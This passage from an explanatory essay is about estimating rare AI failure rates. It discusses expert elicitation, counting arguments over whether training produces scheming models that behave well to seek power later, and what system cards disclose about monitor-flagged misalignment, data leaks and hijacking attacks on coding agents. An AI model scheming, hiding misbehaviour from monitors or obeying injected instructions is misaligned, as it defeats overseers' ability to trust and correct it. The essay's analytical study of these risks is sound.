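Removing the equal-shares part from the first answer gives an underlying belief of (5.9% − 5%) ÷ 0.9, or 1%.

This calculation is too fragile to rely on for rare failures. If the second group had said 9.4% instead of 10.4%, the estimate of the underlying belief would have more than doubled, to about 2.2%, and a difference of one percentage point between small groups of experts could easily be chance. The comparison is more useful as a warning. If the two lists give 5.9% and 10.4%, the company should not report either figure as if the wording made no difference.

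Under Clemen and Ulu's model, subtracting one answer from another should also remove the equal-shares term. Suppose an expert with λ = 10% believes that credential failures occur in 0.6% of runs and false reports in 0.2%. The expert would answer 5.5% to a yes-or-no question about credential failures alone, 5.72% to one about "credentials or a false report", and 5.18% to one about a false report alone. The last two answers include the same 5 points from equal shares, so the difference between them is 0.54 points, close to the expert's real belief of 0.6%. The method depends on the expert treating both questions as a choice between two possibilities and answering precisely enough for such a small difference to be meaningful.

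Sometimes experts should choose their own categories. A security engineer may think about the agent in terms of access rights, and an auditor in terms of false records. Forcing experts to use a common list could make their answers less informative, according to *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently*, which presents a way to combine probabilities given on different lists.

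Under Walley's rules, the lower and upper probabilities do not depend on the categories, but people asked for such a range only partly follow those rules. Smithson, Bartos and Takemura (1999), in *Human Judgment under Sample Space Ignorance*, asked people about a bag of marbles of unknown colours. Before any draw, about 60% gave a range of 0 to 100% for a red marble, as Walley recommends, and 61% gave the same range for "red" as for "blue or yellow". Showing people a sample with more colours did not change their ranges for seen or unseen colours.

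A later experiment, reported in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009), was less encouraging. Smithson and a co-author found that people's lower and upper probabilities also shifted when the wording suggested a different number of possibilities. But when the suggested list conflicted with the correct one, some people widened their range to cover both. Experts who give a range can at least show doubt about the categories, which they cannot do with a single number.

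### Frequencies and sums

The evaluator can also ask for frequencies: "Out of 10,000 runs, how many would end in a violation?" Tversky and Koehler report in *Support Theory* that when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities, their estimates for the parts still add up to more than their estimate for the whole, but by a smaller amount.

When failures are rare, the number of runs in the question can change the estimate. If an expert must answer in whole runs out of 1,000, the smallest answer above zero is one run. An expert who thinks each of twenty failure modes is barely possible, and answers one run for each, has predicted a 2% failure rate. Out of 100,000 runs, the same answers would give 0.02%. The evaluator should choose a number large enough for the expert to express the rates that matter, and show the expert the running total.

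The last step is to compare the sum of the category estimates with the total. When they disagree, the easiest fix is to rescale the estimates, but this can hide the problem. Rescaling the Tel Aviv doctors' four answers to sum to 100% would cut the chance of dying in hospital from 14% to 8.5%. The cut is that large partly because the doctors split survival into three categories and gave an inflated estimate for each. The medical students, who treated survival as a single category, put death in hospital at 21%, and rescaling would barely change that figure. The two groups also differed in experience, so the categories may not explain the whole gap.

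Telling experts to make their answers add up doesn't solve the problem either. The Stanford doctors were told to do this, and gastroenteritis still got twice as much probability on the short list as on the long one. If the parts and the total disagree, the evaluator should show the experts both figures and ask which one they would change and why. An expert who raises the total after remembering a neglected failure mode has given a reason that others can check, but raising it only because the parts sum to more makes the estimate depend on the length of the list.

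## Judging behaviour that has never been observed

A clean test record is weak evidence against rare failures. It can be almost no evidence against scheming, in which a model behaves well in training to gain power later, because a successful schemer passes the same tests as a well-behaved model with no such aim. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* notes that researchers can already produce deceptive behaviour in the laboratory, but that does not show how often ordinary training would create a schemer.

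Estimates therefore rest almost entirely on the prior, and they differ widely. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently and understands its own training. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, suggested a probability of 0.1% or less that schemers would arise spontaneously in future systems. The two questions differ slightly, because Carlsmith assumes a model capable of scheming.

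Testing would do little to close the gap. Suppose that well-behaved models always pass and that a schemer fails one run in 1,000. After 500 clean runs, a 25% prior probability that the model is a schemer falls to 17%, and a prior of 0.1% falls to 0.06%. If a schemer never fails a run, testing changes neither probability.

### Equal weight on what?

Without useful data, one could apply the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possibility when nothing favours one over another. The result depends on how the possibilities are listed. If they are "schemer" and "not a schemer", each gets 1/2, and people's intuitive judgements also tend towards this starting point. Listing several kinds of schemer, or several kinds of non-schemer, would give a different answer.

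The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889 that the problem arises even without long lists. He imagined an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle, and asked how likely a randomly drawn chord of the circle is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

- Pick two random points on the circumference and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first point. The corners cut the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the second point lands on the arc opposite the first. The probability is 1/3.
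- Pick a random radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies in the half of the radius nearer the centre. The probability is 1/2.
- Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

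Each method spreads probability evenly, but over a different quantity. There are infinitely many chords, so an analyst cannot answer the question by listing them all and weighting them equally. The question has a single answer only if someone specifies how the chord is drawn.

### Counting goals

An AI model's possible goals raise the same problem. Carlsmith's report sets out a counting argument that many people have used, explicitly or not, to predict scheming. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the period over which training pushes it to perform. A model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as gold coins or the reward itself. But a schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all future time, because any of these could be a reason to do well in training now and seek power later. By this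 argument, there are "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers.

The strict version of the argument rests on the assumption that every individual model that scores well is equally likely to emerge from training. If so, training will probably select a schemer, other things equal. Carlsmith doubts the assumption because the training method, stochastic gradient descent, may favour one class of models. It adjusts a network in many small steps, and nobody has shown that those steps are equally likely to lead to every high-scoring model.

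Carlsmith uses the analogy of a man called Bob choosing a restaurant. In a later version, Bob's city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican and one Indian. Weighting each restaurant equally gives a 91% chance that he chooses Chinese food, while weighting each cuisine equally gives 33%. If Bob loves Mexican food, both figures could be badly wrong.

Schemer-like goals may vastly outnumber other goals without this mattering, if training favours non-schemers. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each training step could halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps that favour non-schemers would cancel that advantage, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. But selecting for high reward alone doesn't ensure that the steps favour non-schemers, because the argument counts only schemers that already get high reward.

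Carlsmith prefers what he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training avoids it. This argument doesn't establish a specific probability. Carlsmith calls the reasoning "unprincipled and informal" and worries that it may partly reflect how often people around him discuss the risk.

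### The same argument applied to memorising

Belrose and Pope object that the same argument wrongly predicts that training will nearly always produce a network that overfits, meaning one that matches the training examples but fails on new ones. The argument predicts this because, of the functions that fit the training data, far more overfit than learn the underlying pattern.

Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 training problems right is

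19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

Apart from those 992 pairs, a function drawn uniformly at random from that set would give the right sum for only about 5,000 of the 100 million. But in practice, networks trained on this task learn to add. Belrose and Pope also cite experiments in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data but no better than chance on new data. These networks are often close to ones that do well on new data, yet ordinary training doesn't produce them.

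They conclude that indifference reasoning is invalid in general, and they apply the same objection to the hazy version. There are also "lots of ways" to overfit, they argue, but anyone who gave overfitting substantial weight would have been wrong.

Belrose and Pope also consider a narrower principle from the philosopher Michael Huemer, which spreads probability evenly only over the variables that explain the others. If a model had a separate slot for its goal, and the goal explained its behaviour, an analyst could count goals without having to count behaviours. The comparison with overfitting would then not refute the argument about scheming. They reply that networks learn a collection of habits, which observers may later summarise as a goal. Carlsmith answers that explicit goals explain some human behaviour, such as booking a flight to New York because one wants to go there, and could also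 explain an AI's behaviour.

Carlsmith's main reply was that a wrong prediction about overfitting needn't discredit the hazy argument. Suppose Bob also had a choice of 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and went golfing. Predicting a cinema would have been reasonable, though wrong, and Bob's choice of golf reveals little about what food he likes. To rule out scheming, the critics need evidence that training disfavours schemers in particular. Good results on new test data aren't such evidence, because a schemer would do well on those tests too.

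He also asked what should replace indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and there are no clues, it seems right to give each resident a probability of about 1/1,000. This is a fair challenge to anyone who rejects all such reasoning, but it supports the counting argument less than it seems to, because people agree on how to count residents but not on how to count goals. "Make paperclips" could be one goal, or a separate goal for every size and colour of paperclip.

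The addition example therefore shows that functions shouldn't all be given equal weight, which defeats any strict argument that counts them that way. It isn't enough to justify a figure as low as 0.1%, but Belrose and Pope give other reasons for that figure. These include evidence that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape.

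### Counting programs instead

Defenders of the counting argument reply that the critics counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, whose version of the argument Carlsmith cites, says one should count algorithms, meaning ways of computing an answer, and give more weight to those with shorter descriptions.

Such weights can come from a count. Suppose a computer's memory holds N bits and a program uses L of them. The other N − L bits can take any values, so 2^(N−L) of the 2^N possible memories run that program, a share of

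2^(−L).

Each extra bit needed to describe a possibility halves its weight. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes therefore calls the counting argument and the argument from simplicity two sides of the same coin.

A prior of this kind correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. Memorising 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits for the answers alone. If a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, the prior gives it about 2^13,000 times as much weight as the memorised list. So the failed prediction about overfitting is not an objection to counting programs.

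It is harder to say whether this prior favours schemers. Byrnes argues that a specification that leaves the goal open is shorter than one that names helpfulness, and that a capable model with almost any goal would have reason to give the right answers in training. But the length of a specification depends on the language it is written in. A goal that takes 20 fewer bits to express in one language than in another gets about a million times as much weight under the first. With enough data, the choice of language usually stops mattering, but only between hypotheses that predict different data.

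How description length affects training also matters. Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals and can label each with 50 bits. Specifying a typical concept as the goal then takes at most about 50 bits more than specifying the simplest one. In a description-length prior, a 50-bit difference changes a goal's weight by a factor of 2^50, or about a million billion. But if simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other work, the same 50 bits free about 50 parameters in a trillion, which is negligible.

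Carlsmith takes the second view and thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. In a rough calculation, deciding to do well in training takes a schemer ten of 10,000 sequential steps, or 0.1% of the available computation, while representing a more complex goal takes at most a millionth of the model's parameters. Byrnes accepts that the extra reasoning counts against scheming but thinks the effect may be tiny. A prior based only on description length does not take running time into account.

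The training process itself would be a better source of weights. An analyst would ask how often networks that start from the usual random settings and train on the actual data become schemers. Critics of indifference can accept this measure because it depends on facts about training. Hubinger also accepts counting over real network parameters, but says nobody understands them well enough to do it effectively.

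In a small experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a model on a game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the model learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed this. A little well-chosen data can therefore rule out an unwanted goal, at least in a model too simple to know it is in training. A schemer might instead learn what the trainers wanted and provide it while keeping its own goal.

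### Are friendly goals rare in every space?

Some defenders argue that the choice of weights hardly matters. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay claims that most goals differ from human values under every measure that seems reasonable. On this view, we don't need to know the right space of goals, because friendly goals would be common only in a space with a great deal of specific information about human preferences built into it.

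Critics in a 2026 online discussion called this a counting argument about counting arguments, because "almost every reasonable space" again requires a way of weighting the spaces. They compared a list of goals to a map projection. Greenland looks nearly as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and reducing a complicated network to a point in a simpler space can likewise make a class of goals look large or small.

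The defenders have a good partial answer, because Bertrand's three methods all gave moderate probabilities (1/4, 1/3 and 1/2). If every plausible method put the share of friendly goals far below one in a million, the disagreement between methods wouldn't make friendliness likely. But the claim is about goals before training, and the purpose of training is to add specific information. One critic pointed out that most possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would probably not give it legs, yet legs are common because evolution selected for them. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such arguments to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare among possible proteins for chance to have found them.

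The defenders could still be right despite this objection, because evolution selected for legs, while trainers may fail to select for friendliness. In the same discussion, one defender agreed that almost all the work is finding out how the details of training change the initial odds. Even if friendly goals are rare, scheming need not be common, because a model that cares only about its reward in the current episode is unfriendly but isn't a schemer in Carlsmith's terms.

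Another response is to refuse to give a number. One participant challenged this with a bet that pays a billion dollars if AI doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does, imagining that the bettor is safe either way. Almost anyone would take the bet, which implies that they don't think disaster is virtually certain. A sceptic can consistently take it and still refuse bets near even odds, which amounts to holding a range of probabilities. But given Halpern and Koller's limit on invariance, that range can't be narrow under every description without further assumptions.

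### Frameworks that fit the same record

A broader argument applies to every kind of disaster that has never happened. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks give similar values on the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid hitting Earth is canonical, because observations of its orbit bring estimates closer together. The essay argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, even for a reasoner with unlimited computing power.

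The essay first considers rival frameworks that fit the same record. It treats each framework as a programming language in which some futures take longer to describe than others. Disaster through deceptive AI might be simple to describe in one framework, while a future in which institutions adapt might be simple to describe in another. If both frameworks predict everything observed so far equally well, the evidence cannot change the odds between them. Averaging over many models doesn't necessarily help, because changing the language can shift weight from all the high-risk models to all the low-risk ones.

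To see how much this can change an estimate, suppose the high-risk models give a 90% chance of catastrophe and the low-risk models give 1%. The high-risk group takes fewer bits to describe in the first framework, and the low-risk group takes fewer by the same margin in the second.

| Advantage of the favoured group | First framework | Second framework |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 1 bit | 60% | 31% |
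| 10 bits | 90% | 1.1% |

The essay adds that new evidence may lead the frameworks to opposite conclusions. If an AI system finds many unknown security flaws in software, one analyst may conclude that its abilities are outpacing human control, while another may expect the scare to bring regulation before anything worse happens.

Critics reply that ordinary evidence can settle far more than this allows. Astronomers on a planet that had never been hit could still predict the effect of a moon-sized object heading towards it, because they know physics. Similarly, facts about algorithms, economics and politics can be evidence for or against the models behind forecasts of AI risk. In the example with a 10-bit advantage, 20 independent observations, each twice as likely under the low-risk models, would lower the first framework's estimate from 90% to 1.1%. The second framework's estimate would then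 be 1.0%.

The essay answers that physicists agree on how impacts work, but the causes of an AI catastrophe are disputed. Either side can adopt the other's successful account of present-day AI and keep its own forecast of disaster, so both forecasts still fit the record. This is possible if the forecast doesn't depend on the account. But if a forecast of scheming follows from a theory of how training shapes goals, evidence that changes the theory should also change the forecast.

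The critics are therefore more convincing about what could be learned in principle. The mathematics shows what follows if two frameworks predict the same data, but it doesn't show that the real frameworks do so. The essay is more convincing about the present, when people who have seen much the same evidence still hold very different views. According to the Cosmos Institute, published estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity range from 0% to nearly 100%.

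### An event that depends on the framework

The essay's second step concerns how to define an existential catastrophe, which people often describe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No one can tell from a finite stretch of history that a loss is permanent, because recovery might come later. A program that sorts simulated futures into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" has to classify each one after a finite time, so it will misclassify some. The essay argues that each halving of this error needs about one more bit of definition, which analysts can't get from data or computation. They have to supply it from their own frameworks, so different analysts may end up estimating the probabilities of different events.

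This difficulty arises for events defined over an endless future, but an estimator can often avoid it by substituting an event with a fixed date. "Fewer than a million people are alive on 1 January 2100" leaves out some catastrophes, but everyone can tell whether it has happened. The substitution changes the quantity being estimated, as did the company's choice between counting attempts and counting completed violations.

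Scheming is harder to date, because it depends on why a model behaves well. Carlsmith's 25% is the chance that gaining power is a substantial part of the reason. Someone who thinks goals are just summaries of behaviour may find no clear fact about whether a model that has behaved well so far is a schemer. Two people could agree about everything a network does and still classify it differently.

The Cosmos Institute raises a related problem, taken from the philosopher Alan Hájek. To estimate the chance of a unique event, an analyst has to decide what kind of event it is. Human extinction through AI could be classed as a new technology going wrong or as a catastrophe striking a whole species, and each description suggests different comparisons. The Institute concludes that such probabilities cannot be wrong about the world, since a forecast of 30% is compatible with either outcome, but the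 same is true of a 30% forecast for any single election. Election forecasters can build up a record on similar questions, which is a good reason to trust them more. A forecast of extinction is hard to check without such a record, but that does not make it meaningless.

### Intermediate events

An estimator can make progress by finding an earlier event that people with rival frameworks define in the same way but expect at different rates. *Unprecedented Catastrophes* gives the example of an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. Besides agreeing that such an event must come before a catastrophe, both sides have to agree in advance which way it would move their estimates.

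For scheming, the event could be a model taking an apparent opportunity to escape human oversight. Suppose one side expects 10% of newly trained models to take it and the other expects 0.1%. If researchers test 30 independently trained models and none takes it, the result is about 23 times as likely on the second view. Someone who gave the first view a probability of 25% should lower it to 1.4%. If the first model tested takes the opportunity, the evidence favours the first view by 100 to one, and someone who gave that view a probability of 0.1% should raise it to 9%. Thirty runs of one model would be much weaker evidence, because they are not independent.

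The test won't help decide between the two views if the first side expects schemers to recognise the trap, because both sides would then predict that almost no model takes the opportunity. The researchers need to address this problem before the test, for instance by agreeing on what would count as evidence that the models believed the opportunity was real.

If both sides agree that a catastrophe cannot happen without the earlier event, the probability of that event also sets an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is the probability of the earlier event multiplied by the probability that catastrophe follows it. Suppose evidence persuades both sides that the earlier event has at most a 2% chance of happening in the next year. If one side thinks catastrophe would follow 90% of the time and the other thinks 1%, their upper limits are 1.8% and 0.02%. They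 still disagree by a factor of 90, but neither can defend an estimate above 2% for that year.

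## Combining categories and checking the result against other groupings

An evaluator with informative test runs usually has results for several categories and must combine them into one figure. Suppose the company sorts the agent's 500 runs by task again, this time into 400 coding runs with one completed violation and 100 web runs with three. The violation rates are 0.25% for coding and 3% for web tasks, the same as for office work and server administration, and the overall rate again depends on the weight given to each category.

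| Weights | Calculation | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test runs (pooled) | 4/500 | 0.8% | How often does the agent fail on the mix of tasks in the test? |
| Equal | (0.25% + 3%)/2 | 1.6% | How often does it fail on average across the two kinds of task? |
| 10% coding, 90% web | 0.1 × 0.25% + 0.9 × 3% | 2.7% | How often will it fail for a customer who mostly uses it on the web? |

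All three rates are correct, but only the equal-weight average depends on the number of categories. Splitting coding into two categories with the same rate would lower that average to 1.2% and leave the other two rates unchanged.

The rate for the web customer is also much less precise than the pooled rate, because it depends almost entirely on 100 runs. Its standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the pooled rate.

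The mix of models in a sample can differ substantially from the mix in actual use. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) describes an audit of 610 outputs that an automatic check had accepted. One group of models supplied 13.0% of the sample but 32.2% of all accepted outputs, while another supplied 15.0% of the sample and 2.0% of accepted outputs. The researchers report both the raw and weighted error rates.

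When no set of weights is clearly right, it is better to leave the rates separate. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) measures how often clinical AI systems that reached an acceptable diagnosis made a potentially unsafe decision on the way. The rate was 63.6% on hospital cases, 76.2% on the MIMIC-IV dataset and 39.6% on the ASCENT dataset. A pooled rate could fall anywhere between 39.6% and 76.2%, depending on how many cases came from each source.

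### Bounds on the whole and on each part

The clean variant's 500 runs put a 95% upper bound of 0.6% on its failure rate. Suppose those runs consist of 25 in each of 20 task categories, with failure rates p_1 to p_20. The chance that all 500 are clean is

(1 − p_1)^25 × (1 − p_2)^25 × … × (1 − p_20)^25.

For a given average rate, this product is largest when all 20 rates are equal. Uneven rates therefore make a clean test less likely, so the 0.6% bound still holds for the average.

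The bound for any one category, with 25 clean runs, is much weaker at 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or 11.3%. A variant that failed 11.3% of the time in one category and never in the others would fail only 0.56% of the time on average, and would pass all 500 runs one time in twenty. A customer who needs the variant for that one kind of task can't rely on the 0.6% figure.

Twenty separate 95% bounds are also not 95% certain to all hold at once. Suppose every category has a true failure rate just above 11.3%. Each then has almost a 5% chance of 25 clean runs, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one category has only clean runs and gets a bound below its true rate. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) makes the general point that a joint guarantee needs its own justification. Allowing each category a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5% solves the problem but raises each bound to 21.3%.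 When all 500 runs are clean, the overall average gives a tighter bound. If the average of the 20 rates is below 0.6%, none of them can exceed 20 × 0.6%, or 12%.

If the categories are 20 failure modes that could each occur in any run, adding their 0.6% bounds gives 12%, which is needlessly high, as is the 1.8% from adding the bounds for three modes. Every clean run was free of all 20 modes, so the total failure rate is also below 0.6%.

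### How much a clean test can establish

Kaur uses the term evidential ceiling for the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between two hypotheses on a fixed testing budget. To support a claim of safety, the best result a benchmark can give is a clean one. Suppose the question is whether the harm rate is p or some fraction r of p. After n clean trials, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

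[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)]^n.

It therefore takes about −ln τ ÷ (p(1 − r)) clean trials to reduce those odds to a fraction τ of their starting value. Kaur's main figures compare a rate with half that rate and use 520 prompts, the number in the AdvBench collection of harmful requests.

| Higher rate | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut them tenfold | Chance that 520 prompts are clean at the higher rate |
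|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 59% |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 95% |

If no one can run more than 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds for a harm rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that evaluators should then stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

How much evidence a decision requires depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a system is unsafe and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The odds that the system is unsafe must then fall a hundredfold, which takes 915 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1% and 9,204 at 0.1%.

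Dividing a harm into more categories can push the rate of each one below what a benchmark can certify. Suppose a harm with a rate of 1% consists of ten kinds, each with a rate of 0.1%. After 520 clean prompts, the odds for the whole harm have fallen by a factor of nearly 14, but the odds for each kind by a factor of only 1.3. A developer who promises separate evidence on all ten kinds needs about ten times as many prompts, although the model is no more dangerous.

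The scoring rule also affects the rate, because it determines what counts as harm. For a system like the agent, a tenfold reduction in the odds takes 573 clean runs if only completed violations count (a rate of 0.8%) and 227 if blocked attempts count as well (2.0%). A clean 500-run test would be large enough under the broader rule but not under the narrower one. The broader result would still be useful to someone who cares only about completed violations, since an agent that makes no attempts can't complete any. This reasoning doesn't apply to a judge that reaches a higher rate by flagging harmless outputs.

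These figures assume independent prompts. If testers wrote the 520 prompts in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, the test would be only as precise as one with about 274 independent prompts.

A test that separates safe from unsafe models more sharply needs far fewer trials. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. Lowering the odds that much with individual prompts would take about 4,400 clean ones at a harm rate of 0.1%. But the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last. The evaluator also has to know both success rates, which means trying the campaign on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report the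 results of such tests.

### Dividing tests to find failures

Evaluators might hope to get more from a limited number of tests by dividing the possible tasks into categories and testing each one. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, compared this strategy, which software engineers had long trusted, with the same number of tests chosen at random. If the overall failure rate is θ, the chance that n random tests find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − θ)^n. If category i has failure rate θ_i and gets n_i tests, the chance for the divided tests is

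1 − (1 − θ_1)^(n_1) × (1 − θ_2)^(n_2) × …

With 50 equally common categories, one test in each and an overall failure rate of 1%, dividing the tests by category helps most when all the failures are in one category, where half of all tests would fail on average. Even then, the divided tests have a 50% chance of finding a failure, against 39% for 50 random tests. If the failures are spread evenly, the two strategies are equally good. Hamlet and Taylor also varied an earlier simulation by Duran and Ntafos, and random testing was at least 80% as effective as divided testing in every version. In the original simulation, about 32 random tests did as well as 25 divided ones.

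Dividing tasks into categories is better when testers have a good idea of where the failures are. Suppose that 1% of the agent's tasks involve resetting a password, and that it fails half of those. A hundred random tests would have a 39% chance of finding the problem, while ten password resets would have a 99.9% chance. Hamlet and Taylor suggest extra tests for code that has failed before, that an inexperienced programmer wrote, or that somebody changed late in the project. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be extra tests for tools that an earlier version misused.

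When such a test finds no failures, it is only weak evidence that failures are rare. Passing one test in each of 100 categories gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. Showing with 99% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 4.6 million tests drawn from normal use, all without a failure, and choosing categories cleverly does not make up for running fewer. Tests that once found faults are especially weak evidence after those faults are fixed, because passing them shows little about other faults.

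Dividing the tests by category also barely improves the precision of the overall rate when each category's share of the tests matches its share of use. If the company had fixed the numbers of coding and web runs at 400 and 100 in advance, the standard error would be 0.395 percentage points, compared with 0.398 for a purely random sample. The company would gain more precision for a particular customer by shifting runs to the category that matters most to that customer. With 400 web runs and 100 coding runs, the standard error of the web customer's rate would fall from about 1.5 points to 0.8.

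### What system cards disclose

Readers can redo these calculations only if developers publish the counts. AI companies usually report test results in system cards, which they release alongside new models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that the reporting of outside tests varies widely between and within companies, and that the cards often contain little detail about method. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

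The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, one of Kaur's examples, reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, a rate of 1.2%. But the testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which a monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had expanded the categories it tracks from six to eleven, which makes comparison with earlier cards difficult. But it labelled both models under the new scheme, so the longer list doesn't explain the 53% fall. Monitor errors might explain some of it, because the monitor judged the models' written reasoning, and the card reports elsewhere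 that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's.

The card is less helpful on a test of realistic office work because the table has no task counts. Astra's overall rate of misaligned outcomes was 3.4%, and its rates in seven categories ranged from 0% to 6.8%. The simple average of the seven rates is 1.8%, so some categories must count for more than others in the overall figure. Four of the rates are zero, which would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3% in a category with 100 tasks, or up to 0.3% in one with 1,000. When the model also had instructions on when to ask for confirmation, the overall rate fell to 3.0%, while the rate for leaking data rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. Readers can't tell whether that rise is due to chance.

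Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is similarly uneven. Without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The card gives a margin of error for this figure but not the number of prompts. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34%, and most of the gap came from requests about illegal substances. If the 16 areas were weighted equally, the model must have scored more than 13 percentage points below Opus 5 in that area.

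Anthropic gives more information about hidden instructions that try to hijack a coding agent. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 scenarios. An extra safeguard cut successful attempts by 78%, but it cut the number of scenarios with at least one success by only 42%, from 31 to 18.

The same test shows how a pooled rate can be attributed to the wrong system. A safety filter sent about 95% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those requests and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The pooled rate of 9.26% is a reasonable estimate for the whole product in this test, but it almost entirely reflects the older model's failures. We can't conclude from this that Fable 5.1 is safer, because the filter may have left it the easier requests.

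Categories also change between cards. *Section 8*, a summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists three changes: a new category for illegal substances, a split between self-harm and disordered eating, and a merger of two child-safety categories. If an overall score weights every category equally, splitting a category can change the score even when the model behaves the same.

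### Checking an estimate

Repeating an analysis with different reasonable choices shows which conclusions depend on those choices. Pan and colleagues did this with 479 events in which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode during road tests in California. The companies ranked differently by total events than by events per mile. Under a standard model that treats events as independent, Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, and the estimate was nearly twice its standard error. When the researchers allowed for more variation in the counts than that model assumes, the standard error rose by almost half and the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained after the same adjustment.

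Checking a failure rate should begin before anyone sees the results, when the company writes down what counts as a failure, the unit, the categories, the weights and any limit that a category must meet. *MERCI Cards* (2026) recommends setting these limits in advance so that nobody can choose them to fit the scores. Its own trial shows why they are needed, because a system with an average score of 0.92 would have failed a minimum of 0.80 in two categories. The researchers had set no minimum beforehand, so they recorded no decision to release the system. A limit for each category also requires enough runs, since one failure in 25 runs is a rate of 4%.

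After the test, the company recalculates the estimate under several groupings that it could have defended in advance. Each time, it should first calculate the plain observed frequency. If the frequency changes, the new analysis measures something different, unless the company has also changed the judge. If only the estimate changes, the cause is the prior or how the analyst uses it. The table applies this check to the agent, using prior calculations and a range already worked out for its 500 runs.

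| Analysis | Observed frequency | Estimate | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed violations per run, one failure mode, uniform prior | 0.8% | 1.0% | Starting point |
| Twenty failure modes, one pseudo-count each | 0.8% | 4.6% | Prior |
| Twenty failure modes sharing one pseudo-count | 0.8% | 1.0% | Only the labels |
| Walley's range with s = 2, any number of modes | 0.8% | 0.8% to 1.2% | Set of priors instead of one |
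| Separate uniform priors for coding and web, same mix as the test | 0.8% | 1.2% | Prior |
| The same two priors, 90% web use | 2.7% | 3.6% | Estimand |
| Blocked attempts also count, one uniform prior | 2.0% | 2.2% | Estimand |

Of the 2.6-percentage-point rise from the first row to the web customer's 3.6%, 0.2 points come from giving coding and web tasks separate priors and 2.4 from the change in use. An analyst who compared only those two estimates might attribute the whole rise to the customer's tasks.

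The range from 0.8% to 4.6% mixes answers to three different questions and depends on which analyses somebody thought to include, so it is not a confidence interval. Averaging the rows would not help, because adding more versions of one analysis would pull the average towards it. The company should answer each question separately, then decide which priors it can defend. Few people would defend the prior behind the 4.6% estimate, which gives the first run a 95% chance of failing. Without that estimate, the estimates for completed violations on the original mix of tasks all lie between 0.8% and 1.2%.

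The company should also publish the raw counts, including any overlap between categories. Suppose reviewers reread the transcripts and find that one of the three credential violations also involved a false report. The agent now has three runs with credential misuse and two with a false report, but still only four failed runs. Hamlet and Taylor deal with overlapping categories by treating the overlap as a category of its own:

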